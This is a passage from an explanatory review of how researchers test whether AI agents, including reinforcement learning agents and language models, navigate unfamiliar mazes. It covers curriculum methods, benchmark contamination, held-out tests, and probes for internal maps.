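TRACED's lead over the other adaptive methods is less general than it looks from the averages. It beat ACCEL by 12 points on average, but about half of that came from Labyrinth and a second version of it, and it did worse than ACCEL in Sixteen Rooms. Robust PLR reached 92 per cent in Labyrinth and 65 per cent overall after 20,000 updates, but this took 31.8 hours, so TRACED's main advantage over it was speed.

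The wall-follower described earlier would solve every one of the 51×51 mazes within the time limit of over 5,000 actions. A loop-free maze of this size has at most 26 × 26 = 676 rooms, joined by 675 openings. As before, the wall-follower passes each opening at most twice, so it needs no more than about 2,700 forward moves and 1,800 turns. The best trained agents averaged 27 per cent on these mazes, so training had not reliably produced this method or any other that works at that size.

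### Could the training generator have made the test mazes?

The two largest sets of mazes are clearly outside the training range, because the generator only makes 15×15 grids. The smaller mazes are harder to classify. If the outer wall takes up the edge of the grid, 13 × 13 = 169 cells remain inside it. Dividing this space into four rooms takes two walls of 13 cells that cross in the middle, with four doorways:

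13 + 13 − 1 − 4 = 21 wall cells.

The generator allows up to 60 walls, so it could produce this four-room layout, which has 21. But there are about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to place 21 walls in 169 cells, and only 1,296 of them make four equal rooms with one doorway in each dividing wall. The TRACED agents took 93 million steps in training, so they cannot have started more than 93 million mazes. Random placement would almost certainly never have given them a four-room maze.

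The generator could not fill the same space with a loop-free maze of the usual kind, in which passages and walls are one cell wide. Such a maze has 7 × 7 = 49 rooms and 48 openings, which leaves 169 − 97 = 72 wall cells, more than the limit of 60.

The generator is therefore very unlikely to produce the four-room layout, while its rules prevent it from producing a full loop-free maze. Editing makes it less certain that an improbable layout is held out, because the program keeps changing mazes in whatever direction raises their priority. Cho and colleagues found that the number of walls and the length of the shortest route both grew much faster under TRACED than under ACCEL. Labyrinths also have many walls and long routes, so late in training the agents may have practised on mazes that resembled them in these ways. Comparing each test maze with the most similar mazes in the program's store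 would show how new it was.

An agent may also fail at something well within the generator's range. Cho and colleagues used TRACED to train a simulated two-legged walker on generated terrain that included stairs, gaps, stumps and rough ground. The resulting agents crossed gentle slopes every time, but succeeded in only 3 per cent of attempts on a test with stairs and 2 per cent on one with wide gaps. A low score on a designed test can therefore reflect difficulty alone, as it could for the circular mazes of 2019.

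### When random mazes teach very little

Adaptive methods have the largest advantage when few randomly generated problems are useful. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) gave agents both a maze and a task, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. The mazes had one to six equal rooms, with doors that might be locked. The generator chose tasks and mazes independently, so many tasks involved objects that were missing or out of reach, and only 2.7 per cent of the problems were solvable.

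Agents trained by domain randomisation scored zero on most of the 150 hand-designed test problems, while agents trained with robust PLR or ACCEL solved many of the same problems every time. The researchers then restricted the tasks to objects present in the maze, which made 83.4 per cent of the training problems solvable. With this change, agents trained by domain randomisation succeeded in about 92 per cent of test attempts and matched those trained with the adaptive methods. Most of their earlier disadvantage had come from practising on impossible problems. Random walls can also cut off the goal in an ordinary maze, so unsolvable training mazes may partly explain domain randomisation's low scores in the TRACED experiment.

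This experiment used hand-designed tests, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar types of maze because all but six of the 150 problems used the same arrangement of rooms as the training mazes. Some were still very hard. In one six-room problem, robust PLR never succeeded, and the two versions of ACCEL succeeded in 4 and 8 per cent of attempts. Since the layout was familiar, the difficulty must have come from the task or the placement of the objects. In a problem labelled as a maze of walls, robust PLR succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and ACCEL in 42 per cent, but the confidence intervals were very wide because each method had only five agents.

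Mead and colleagues studied a similar problem by adding a key and a locked door to ordinary grid mazes. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both and walk around the door. The agent learns to fetch the key only in the few mazes where the door blocks every route to the goal. Such mazes become harder to find by random sampling as the grid grows.

The researchers proposed a new estimate of regret that measures missed opportunities. Suppose the agent's network predicts a return of 0.8 partway through an episode, perhaps because the goal has come into view, but the agent ends with nothing. The new estimate is then high, while positive value loss doesn't count the shortfall. The program sets the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved, so that impossible mazes don't get high scores. With this estimate, PLR went from doing extremely poorly on the key-and-door tests to being the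 best of the replay methods.

They also returned to the idea of a trained teacher, this time one that builds the maze while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view. The teacher can be rewarded for each addition instead of once for the whole maze at the end. Agents trained this way did best on the key-and-door tests, and their lead grew as the researchers enlarged the training grids from 13×13 to 17×17 and 21×21. Training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, so the simpler methods may be preferable for small mazes.

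### The same mazes since 2020

Researchers have reused many of the same test mazes. Cho and colleagues took theirs from papers published in 2020 and 2021, and Mead and colleagues adapted a set of eight from earlier work for their key-and-door tests. Reuse makes papers easier to compare. But each new method has to do well on these mazes to look like progress, so the mazes gradually become part of how researchers develop methods, even if no agent ever trains on them.

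When researchers test many variants of a method, one may score highest by luck, as with repeated submissions to a secret test set. The average scores in the TRACED comparison have standard errors of 3 to 5 percentage points, so the best of many equally good variants could easily appear to set a new record.

More random seeds would reduce that effect, but researchers could still fit a method to these particular mazes. The 12 mazes also represent only about seven types, since they include two labyrinths, two versions of Sixteen Rooms, two corridor mazes and three designs called Maze. A method that favours long corridors during training will score higher on several of them.

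Cho and colleagues first trained one TRACED agent and one ACCEL agent for 45,000 updates and tracked their success rates in the test mazes. Both rates peaked and then fluctuated, so the researchers chose to report TRACED after 10,000 updates. Their motive was reasonable, but they used test results to decide when to stop. A method's published score may then be higher than it would be on mazes nobody had looked at.

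Results for a single maze are especially unreliable. Cho and colleagues made small changes to two of TRACED's settings and trained one agent with each version. The agents' success rates in the large corridor maze ranged from 0 to 94 per cent. When they doubled the number of mazes the agents ran in parallel, average success over the 12 mazes rose slightly, to 72 per cent, but success in the small corridor maze fell from 49 to 10 per cent. Showing that a method has taught agents to solve corridors, or any other single type of maze, requires testing many agents on several mazes of that type.

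Furelos-Blanco and colleagues avoided some of these problems by tuning their methods on a separate set of 300 generated problems.

### Looking for the worst mazes in a large sample

In *No Regrets* (2024), Alexander Rutherford and colleagues examined the field's methods and found that the usual estimates of regret correlate with how often the agent succeeds rather than with true regret, according to a summary by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. A teacher using these estimates may therefore spend much of its time on mazes the agent can already solve.

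Rutherford and colleagues proposed sampling for learnability, a method that chooses mazes by their learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the maze. Learnability is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and is highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. Measuring p takes many extra attempts. Later results are mixed. Cho and colleagues found that the method did about as well as TRACED in a navigation task with several agents. Mead and colleagues found that it did poorly in the key-and-door mazes, perhaps because its score depends only on whether the agent succeeded, not on what happened along the way.

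*No Regrets* also introduced a test that uses a large random sample of mazes instead of a few hand-designed ones. The researcher generates 10,000 solvable mazes, ranks them by the agent's success rate and reports the average success rate on the worst 1 per cent, or some other share. This figure is called the conditional value at risk.

Suppose one agent succeeds in 95 per cent of its attempts at every maze, while another always solves 95 per cent of the mazes and never solves the rest. Both average 95 per cent, but in the worst 1 per cent of mazes the first agent still succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the second never does.

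The researcher has to use fresh attempts to measure success rates in the worst mazes, because some mazes score low by chance. If the first agent makes ten attempts at each of the 10,000 mazes, it will succeed only about seven times in each of the 100 mazes with the lowest scores. Reusing those attempts would give a success rate of about 69 per cent, although the agent's true rate in those mazes is 95 per cent.

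This test can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. In the experiment by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, robust PLR and ACCEL had similar average success rates on 10,000 sampled problems, but ACCEL did better on the hardest ones. Using so many mazes also makes it much harder to tune a method to particular layouts.

However, all the mazes come from one generator. If that generator was also used in training, even a test on the worst 1 per cent is a same-distribution test. The same is true of some other tests described as zero-shot transfer to unseen environments. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, for example, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) tested agents on randomly generated environments that they had excluded from training. Such tests suit the theory of regret, because its guarantee covers only mazes the teacher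 can build.

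## How do agents built on pretrained models fare, and can a maze be new to them?

The best agents built on pretrained models now solve many mazes without practising on them first. On text versions of nine rodent experiments, one model scored higher than a rough estimate for trained rodents, though the test was easier in some ways than the original experiments. It is hard to show that any type of maze is new to such an agent, because developers train the underlying model on huge amounts of text, images or video, much of it from the internet. That material includes maze puzzles, methods for solving them and descriptions of classic experiments with rats, and nobody can list the types of maze it leaves out.

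A new maze configuration is still easy to make. There are about 6 × 10⁴² loop-free mazes of 10 by 10 cells, so a freshly generated one has almost certainly never appeared online. It is harder to ensure that a type of maze is new to a pretrained model. Beyret and colleagues could hold out circular mazes by not generating any during training, but a pretrained model's training data may already include, for example, the fact that a good rat avoids entering the same arm of a radial maze twice. A laboratory rat also has past experience, but not of published accounts of the experiment.

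### Nine rodent tasks drawn in text

In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) tested language models on simplified versions of nine rodent experiments. Five are mazes, including the radial maze and the Morris water maze, a pool in which a mouse must find a hidden platform. The other four test conditioning and memory. A program draws each apparatus in text characters, and the model replies with up to eight actions at a time, choosing from step forward, turn left, turn right and stay. It can also keep notes of up to 500 characters.

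The prompt is the same for every task. It tells the model to maximise its reward but never names the goal. These were the average success rates over the nine tasks:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tabular reinforcement learner | 31.2% |
| Random action | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% |
| Approximate rodent reference | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |

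The models differed most clearly in the radial maze. No open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) succeeded in more than 10 per cent of trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial. But it had only ten trials in each view, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 72 per cent.

The tabular learner starts with no knowledge and stores a separate value for each action in each situation it has met. It scored 98 and 100 per cent on two conditioning tasks but 0 per cent on the spatial mazes. That zero is a poor measure of the skill a maze requires, because random movement probably solved some mazes that the learner did not. If the zero covers all five mazes, a random agent that also scored 0 on them would have to average 86 per cent on the other four tasks to reach its overall 38 per cent.

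### A map with the goal on it

The default view gives the model a drawing of the whole apparatus from above, which in some tasks includes the goal. Even the water maze's platform, which a mouse cannot see, appears as a symbol. Bugaud also ran a simple search program that uses the drawing to find a route to the goal marker, and it succeeded every time the marker was visible. A model can therefore do well on these tasks by reading a map, without exploring the maze or remembering where it has been.

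Newer models can solve most mazes shown to them as pictures. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96 per cent, GPT-5.4 91 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 per cent. The models converted each picture into a text grid and then listed possible paths step by step, often using thousands of words of reasoning. They stopped searching when a path was too long to list. This is a valid way to solve a maze, but it depends on seeing the whole maze at once.

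The prompt also gives the model more help than a rat gets, by telling it that it is in a behavioural experiment and advising it to track its position and test hypotheses. A model trained on text about rodent research might recognise the apparatus from its shape and guess what the experimenter wants.

The scoring raises the results further, because the overall score takes each model's best view for each task. The program can draw a task from above, as a partial view around the agent, or as a rough first-person scene. If a model's true success rate were 70 per cent in all three views, its best result with ten trials per view would average about 82 per cent through luck alone. Bugaud reports that using only the view from above lowers the overall scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between about 72 and 82 per cent, a range that includes the rodent reference.

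The rodent reference is rough. Bugaud estimated it from published learning curves, converting measures such as path length into success rates, without testing rodents on an equivalent task. The estimates describe animals after 4 to 30 training sessions, whereas the models had none on these tasks. This difference puts the models at a disadvantage, although most other differences disadvantage the rodents. The comparison therefore cannot show which would do better on a first encounter with the same maze.

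Small changes to the interface also affect scores. In separate runs with 15 trials per task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score ranged from 20 to 57 per cent, depending on how many past exchanges it was given, how many actions it chose at once and how the prompt was worded. A low score may therefore reflect an awkward interface as much as poor navigation.

The published comparison ends with Claude Opus 4.7. A higher score from a newer model would be hard to interpret because the model may have trained on the tasks and prompt, which are publicly available through the *CheeseBench* page on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software.

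### Language models in the Animal-AI arena

A model that moves through a three-dimensional arena cannot rely on an overhead map. In 2024, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* put the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in control of the Animal-AI agent. Each model made three attempts at each of the 40 tasks that children had attempted in the earlier study.

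The models received an image from the agent's camera and wrote short commands, such as turning 90 degrees or moving ten units. They passed some of the easiest tests but few of the harder ones, and the children did better overall. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate on tests with fixed obstacles rose to about the upper quartile of the ten best competition entrants. That result comes from only 12 attempts at four tasks, and the example did not help the other two models on those tests.

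Clumsy controls probably made the models fail some tests they would otherwise have passed. The models saw only one image after each set of commands, so a model that turned halfway round could miss food that it had turned past. They could also write commands at most 30 times per episode, while the children could adjust their course continuously. All three models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

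The researchers used the models as released, without training them for these tests, but the published Testbed could already have been in the models' training data.

### A video model trained on one type of maze

Researchers can still control the last stage of training, even if they know little about the first. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with Wan2.2, a pretrained model that generates video from a picture and a written prompt. Given a picture of a maze, the model has to produce a video of a ball moving from the start to the goal.

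The model first trained on example videos of one maze type. It then trained with reinforcement learning, generating eight videos for each maze and learning from how they compared. Software tracked the ball, and the reward depended mainly on how much of the shortest route the ball followed. The table shows the results for a model trained only on 3D mazes, which are drawn as solid structures with depth. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

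| Test | Success before maze training | Success after training on 3D mazes | Exact shortest route after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D mazes | 31.9% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Regular grid mazes | 6.9% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| Irregular mazes with curved paths | 12.5% | 39.2% | 6.9% |
| Sokoban | 11.1% | 23.6% | 0.0% |

Some skill carried over to every new type of maze when judged by success rate, but almost none did when judged by exact routes. In regular mazes, the ball followed on average 5.4 per cent of the shortest route before leaving it. In some successes, the ball may have passed through a wall, or a wall may have vanished during the video. Liu and colleagues knew that walls could vanish and rewarded videos that kept the maze unchanged.

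The first column is the baseline when the pretraining data are unknown, because the original model already reached the goal in nearly a third of 3D mazes.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning consistently improves transfer to new maze types compared with training on examples alone, but its results are more mixed. For models trained on Sokoban, reinforcement learning raised the success rate in regular mazes from 0.5 to 48.6 per cent but lowered it in irregular mazes from 22.2 to 19.2 per cent. The text also reports that a model trained on mazes with traps had perfect success in 3D mazes, while the table gives 73.6 per cent.

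### Games left out of training

Video games offer larger worlds to explore, and researchers can leave a whole game out of an agent's training. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained an agent based on the company's Gemini model to play with a keyboard and mouse. The agent learned first from people playing seven commercial games and three research environments, then through reinforcement learning. The team then tested it in ASKA and Minecraft, two games left out of this training.

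They chose Minecraft because it is widely covered online, so it tests whether the agent can use Gemini's existing knowledge of a game the agent has never played. They chose ASKA, which went on sale in an unfinished version in June 2024, as a game that would be new to Gemini as well. That is plausible but not certain, because ASKA had been available for about 18 months when the report appeared. ASKA also resembles the training games, which include Valheim, another survival game about Vikings.

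SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in both ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft, it completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the earlier agent. To gauge how hard the tasks were, the team recruited people who had never played these games. It counted only their first attempts, because players learned the rules and layout within two or three tasks. On selected tasks, these attempts succeeded about 32 per cent of the time in ASKA and 19 per cent in Minecraft.

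Navigation was only part of this test, which also involved fighting, gathering materials and using menus. Still, the agent more often failed because it explored poorly, while people more often ran out of time.

Pretraining alone did not make Gemini a competent player. Two versions without game training succeeded in only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of tasks in the training environments. The Minecraft result suggests that pretraining may still have mattered a great deal once the agent had learned to use the controls.

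A more recent agent transferred between game engines, the software that games run on. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, trained a small pretrained model on 150 hours of computer-generated play in Minecraft and Roblox. They tested it on five games in Unreal Engine, including an obstacle run and an escape task. It averaged 0.640 on a normalised scale, while the best commercial model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.473.

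This last stage of training had already covered the skills, though not in this engine. The researchers chose their training games partly by surveying public benchmarks for the most common skills. They also did not control what the original model had seen before they trained it. *3A-VLA* (2026), which reports transfer to six other games, acknowledges the same problem: "Target-title exposure during pretraining cannot be excluded."

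### Private mazes, altered rules and open records

One remedy is to build new tests and keep them private. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) made 135 small puzzle games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players receive no instructions and must discover both the rules and the goal. Only 25 of the games are public, and the designers deliberately made the private ones different from these.

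They also had a practical test of novelty. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. A maze researcher could apply the same test to maze types. A wall-following program solves every loop-free maze, so 50 generators of loop-free mazes might count as only one type.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent on it, although it had reached 82.2 per cent on CheeseBench. The difference reflects the scoring method as well as novelty. ARC-AGI-3 squares a player's efficiency relative to people, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person earns 1 per cent for that level.

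Later scores were much higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 55 hidden games with the standard interface and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Given extra programming tools, it wrote a maze solver for a maze-like game with guards. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97 per cent. These models can work out unfamiliar games of this kind, some of which involve finding a route.

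An agent can be trained on the games' format even if the games themselves are kept secret. In an earlier ARC test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or named the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training. A developer can also generate thousands of similar games for practice without seeing the hidden ones.

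Comparing two private tests can help detect this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, a separate private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. In a Witness game with common rules, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than the previous version. Ning thought these results were consistent with the model having practice on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game could be an isolated failure and that the results did not rule out a broader improvement.

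Changing the rules of a familiar maze is easier than inventing a new one. In CheeseBench, for example, an experimenter could put the usual goal symbol in an empty corner and the reward somewhere unmarked. A model that relied on the symbol's usual meaning would keep returning to it, while one that learned from reward would start to search elsewhere. The experimenter would need the original version as a control, and also a version with no symbol, because an unmarked goal is harder to find.

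Private tests also have practical drawbacks. *Schema* (2026) used only the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games because the hidden ones are not generally available to academic researchers. Running a commercial model on a hidden test can expose the questions to the model's developer. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize at first declined to test that model because Anthropic's terms required the company to retain the data.

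Developers could address the problem more directly by publishing a searchable record of their training data. Researchers could then look for a maze type by its name, its usual drawings and the code that generates it. Finding nothing would not prove that the type was new to the model, since the data might contain the same structure under another name. At a minimum, developers could state when data collection ended and experimenters could record when the maze type was invented, so that readers can check that the maze came later.

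## Does solving an unfamiliar maze show that the agent has a map?

Solving an unfamiliar maze does not show that the agent has a map, because an agent can reach the goal without storing anything about the layout. The 2×2 agent in the 2019 Animal-AI experiment reached the food in 78 per cent of 3×3 mazes, although its network had no memory and could not have built a map as it explored. So even when a maze type is certainly new to an agent, a high score does not show how the agent found its way.

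A map here means stored information about a maze's layout that lets an agent choose a route it has never taken. To show that an agent has one, an experimenter has to rule out simpler ways of reaching the goal.

### Five strategies and how to tell them apart

Each change in this table exposes an agent that relies on one strategy alone:

| Strategy | Change to the maze | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|
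| Approach a visible goal | Put a transparent barrier in front of the goal | Runs into the barrier and keeps pushing |
| Follow walls | Put the goal beside a wall detached from the one the agent is following | Circles without reaching the goal |
| Search systematically, for example room by room | Return the agent to the start and leave the goal in place | Takes as long as it did the first time |
| Remember places it has visited | Open a gap that shortens the known route | Repeats the known route |
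| Plan on an internal map | Block the known route, leaving two detours that the agent has explored but never used to reach the goal | Takes the shorter detour at the first attempt |

An experimenter usually needs several of these changes. An agent that is no faster on its second trip may be searching, following walls or approaching a goal it can see. In the last test, the shorter detour should first lead away from the goal, because otherwise an agent that only tracks the goal's direction would choose it too. An agent could also choose correctly between two detours by luck, so the test needs many mazes.

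Tolman used a maze shaped like a plus sign to distinguish between two explanations of what a rat has learned. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm and turns right to find food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm. A rat that has learned to turn right goes into the west arm, while one that has learned the food's location turns left into the east arm.

A similar test works for artificial agents. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), agents trained with PPO had to stop in a reward zone on a straight track, and on half the trials nothing marked the zone. They could have found the unmarked zone by counting time steps or by tracking the distance they had covered. They still stopped in the right place at unfamiliar speeds, which rules out counting time steps.

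### Rats that learned without a reward

Hugh Blodgett introduced the idea of latent learning in 1929, and Tolman developed it. Blodgett let rats run a maze for several days without food at the end. When food appeared, they soon made about as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of experiment, in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. They ignored the food and water they passed. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats hurried to whichever they needed.

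A habit that forms only when a reward follows a turn cannot explain this, because the rats had learned something about the maze before it was useful to them. But a rat could do the same by remembering a single route past the water, so the result does not show that the rats had a map of the whole maze.

### Fifteen trained goals and five withheld ones

Lampinen and colleagues ran a version of this test on artificial agents, withholding goals rather than mazes. Each maze was a grid of small rooms containing 20 objects, and the agent saw only the 5×5 block of squares around it. In training, the agent had to find 15 of the objects when told to. The other five were never its target in that maze, although it passed them many times. The withheld objects differed from maze to maze.

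One agent trained with reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes of 7×7 rooms. Another learned to imitate the shortest routes in 100 mazes of 5×5 rooms, which it received as text. Both were much worse at finding withheld objects than at finding trained ones from new starting points. Even when they did find withheld objects, they may sometimes have explored until they came across them.

Tests with the withheld objects showed that much of what these agents had learned was tied to particular goals. An experimenter who tested only the trained objects might have concluded that the agents knew their way around the mazes. The agents had been in these mazes before, so too little time to learn the layout is unlikely to explain the result.

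The researchers then gave the agents records of earlier episodes, chosen by a procedure that had advance information about which ones would help. The records significantly improved the search for withheld objects in both versions, but scores stayed well below those for trained objects. The reinforcement learning agent failed on withheld objects even with the records when each training episode had one target instead of five in a row.

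The improvement is not clear evidence of a map either. In the imitation version, the records had to include the target object and begin at or near the agent's starting point. The agent could therefore have followed a recorded path without working out a new one.

### Rats, people and three algorithms

Researchers can also compare an animal's path with the paths that different algorithms would take, as de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) did in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*. Their maze was a square platform of 10 by 10 removable sections with a hidden goal that never moved. Removing sections left gaps that forced detours, and putting them back created shortcuts.

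Nine rats ran a physical maze and 18 people explored a virtual one. All of them first learned to find the goal with every maze section in place. They then faced 25 layouts in the same order, with ten trials per layout. Each trial in a layout had a different starting point and a 45-second limit.

The researchers compared three kinds of reinforcement learning algorithm:

- A model-free algorithm stores how good each action has been in each place. It does not know how the places connect.
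- A model-based algorithm learns which places connect and searches through possible routes before it moves.
- A successor representation stores which places the agent tends to reach from each starting place, and separately how rewarding each place is.

The last of these calculates the value of a place s as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where R(s′) is the reward at place s′, and M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits counting for less. Suppose an agent's usual route passes a water bowl after two moves and reaches food after three, and each extra move multiplies a visit's weight by 0.9. M is then 0.9² = 0.81 for the bowl and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for the food. If the agent becomes thirsty and water is now worth 1, the starting place immediately has a value of 0.81 for finding water. The agent does not have to learn the layout again.

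An algorithm of this kind can therefore show latent learning without planning a route. It has more difficulty adapting to a new wall, because M describes the old layout until the agent gains more experience.

De Cothi and colleagues compared the algorithms with each rat or person by making every algorithm follow the subject's path. At each step, they calculated the probability that the algorithm would have chosen the subject's next move. The successor representation best matched the subject's moves in 70 per cent of human trials and 60 per cent of rat trials. The model-free algorithm was the worst match overall for both species.

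The successor representation matched people's choices better than the model-based algorithm did, which success rates alone would not have shown. When the researchers let the algorithms choose their own moves, the model-based one reached the goal most often and came closest to human performance overall, but it took different paths from the people. People's paths resembled the model-based algorithm's more closely in the first five trials of each layout, so they may have planned more when a layout was new.

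The comparison can show only which of the three algorithms fits best. None of them accounted for a rat's need to avoid danger or find a safe place to groom, which may explain why they all fitted rats less well than they fitted people.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Researchers can examine an artificial agent's network directly. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could not see or feel walls. Each agent was given the goal's position relative to its start and sensed only its own movement. If it tried to move forward and stayed where it was, it had probably hit something.

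The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of attempts in virtual copies of real houses they had never visited, and they spent most of their time near walls. Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a version of the Bug algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. This version knew in advance whether to turn left or right at each wall, and it reached the goal every time without a map.

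The agents took more efficient routes than the Bug algorithm. They averaged 62.9 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the algorithm, on a measure that scores a failed attempt as zero and a successful one as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. The agents also relied on memory. They almost never succeeded when they could use only the current observation, and their performance improved as they could use more past steps, up to about 1,000.

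To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied an agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second agent, which then made the same trip from the start. The second agent cut out detours and averaged 85.0 per cent on the efficiency measure, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. The copied memory accounts for only about 13 points of that increase, because a second agent that began with an empty memory averaged about 72 per cent. A memory from an untrained network was no better than an empty one. The trained agent's memory helped equally on the return journey, so it held more than a sequence of moves in one direction.

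Another network used the same memory to draw a plan of the open floor near the agent's path. The researchers scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. If the drawn plan and the true plan each covered 100 squares, about 49 squares would match for trained agents and about 22 for untrained ones.

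This is good evidence that the memory contained information about the layout, including parts the agent had not visited. It is weaker evidence that the original agent used that information to plan, because Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent to use a transplanted memory, while the original agent never had to repeat a trip.

They also found no conclusive evidence that such floor plans could be recovered from agents with depth cameras, which navigated more efficiently. Sight may have made a map less useful. An agent can therefore navigate well without having a map that this method would detect.

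### What a memory probe can establish

A probe is a separate program that tries to read information from an agent's internal state. Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) set out a careful procedure in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, which introduced a set of tasks called Memory Maze:

1. Train a network with memory on recorded first-person journeys through many random mazes.
2. Freeze the network, so that the probe cannot change what it remembers.
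3. Train the probe to predict the positions of the walls from the frozen memory, together with the viewer's position and direction.
4. Test the probe on new mazes, and score only the second half of each journey, when the network has had time to see most of the maze.

The best network allowed the probe to classify 94.0 per cent of squares correctly as wall or floor in 9×9 mazes, and 80.5 per cent in 15×15 mazes. The baselines change how these numbers look. A network that used only the current image scored 84.1 and 78.7 per cent, because many squares are the same in every maze. Memory therefore removed

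(94.0 − 84.1)/(100 − 84.1) ≈ 62 per cent

of the remaining errors in the small mazes, but only about 8 per cent in the large ones.

Pasukonis and colleagues also checked whether the probe's accuracy came from the probe itself rather than the network. With an untrained network, the probe did only slightly better than a fixed guess, so most of the information must have come from what the trained network had learned. But a script chose the recorded journeys, so the result shows that the network remembered the walls, not that an agent would use that memory to choose a route.

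A separate experiment came closer to showing that an agent has a map. When the researchers also trained an agent to remember where objects were, the average number of targets it reached in 11×11 mazes rose from 31.4 to 44.5. Remembering locations probably helped it navigate, although the extra training may have helped in other ways.

The result also depends on the type of probe. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe that could learn complex patterns identified 75.7 per cent of the cells in an 11×11 grid from a language model's internal activity, while a simpler linear probe identified 39.1 per cent. A probe may therefore fail because the information is missing or only because the probe cannot read it.

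### What paths reveal

Researchers can learn a lot from an agent's path without examining its network. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) trained PPO agents to find a hidden platform near one corner of a square pool. They used an image classifier to sort the paths into five classes: stuck, circling, testing a corner, indirect and direct. The classifier agreed with human labels about 80 per cent of the time.

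Landmarks strongly affected the mix of path types. When each wall had its own colour, the agents learned to go directly to the platform. When all the walls looked alike, nothing distinguished the correct corner from the others. The classifier still labelled about a quarter of the agents' paths as direct, because in those episodes the first corner they tried happened to be correct.

One direct path is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows where the goal is. An experimenter has to look at its paths from many starting points. The platform was always in the same corner for these agents, so even consistently direct paths would show that they had learned this pool, not that they could map a new one.

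Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied paths and memory together in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. Their agents searched for food and water in a large grid world with predators, with a new arena for each episode. The agents first made widening loops from their starting point, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred patches they had visited recently or where they had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met predators.

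A linear probe could estimate an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and future better than chance. The researchers interpret the future estimates as a sign of planning. But an agent that moves in regular loops would also be predictable, so this evidence suggests planning without proving it.

The researchers had trained the agents to report their own position as well as to find food. Without the position training, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The agents could evidently do well in small arenas without a record of position that this probe could read. In a 2026 article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan acknowledge that it is very difficult to distinguish planning from a simple rule by behaviour alone.

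### Is transfer enough?

Under the provisional definition from the Animal-AI proposal, an agent has navigation skill if it reaches goals in new types of maze, whatever its method. This definition suits someone choosing a delivery robot, who needs the robot to arrive whether or not it has a map. It also avoids tying navigation to a single method, which would be a mistake if agents with cameras can navigate well without a detectable map.

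Held-out scores can show, for example, that an agent reaches the goal in 60 per cent of circular mazes although it trained on none, or that it transfers better to some types of maze than to others, but they do not show that the agent plans or that it will cope with a type nobody has tested.

The other view is that a claim of skill needs evidence of how the agent succeeds. The main advantage of such evidence is that it supports more precise predictions than any list of success rates. For example, anyone who knows that an agent follows walls can predict that it will solve every loop-free maze, given enough time, and can describe mazes in which it will fail.

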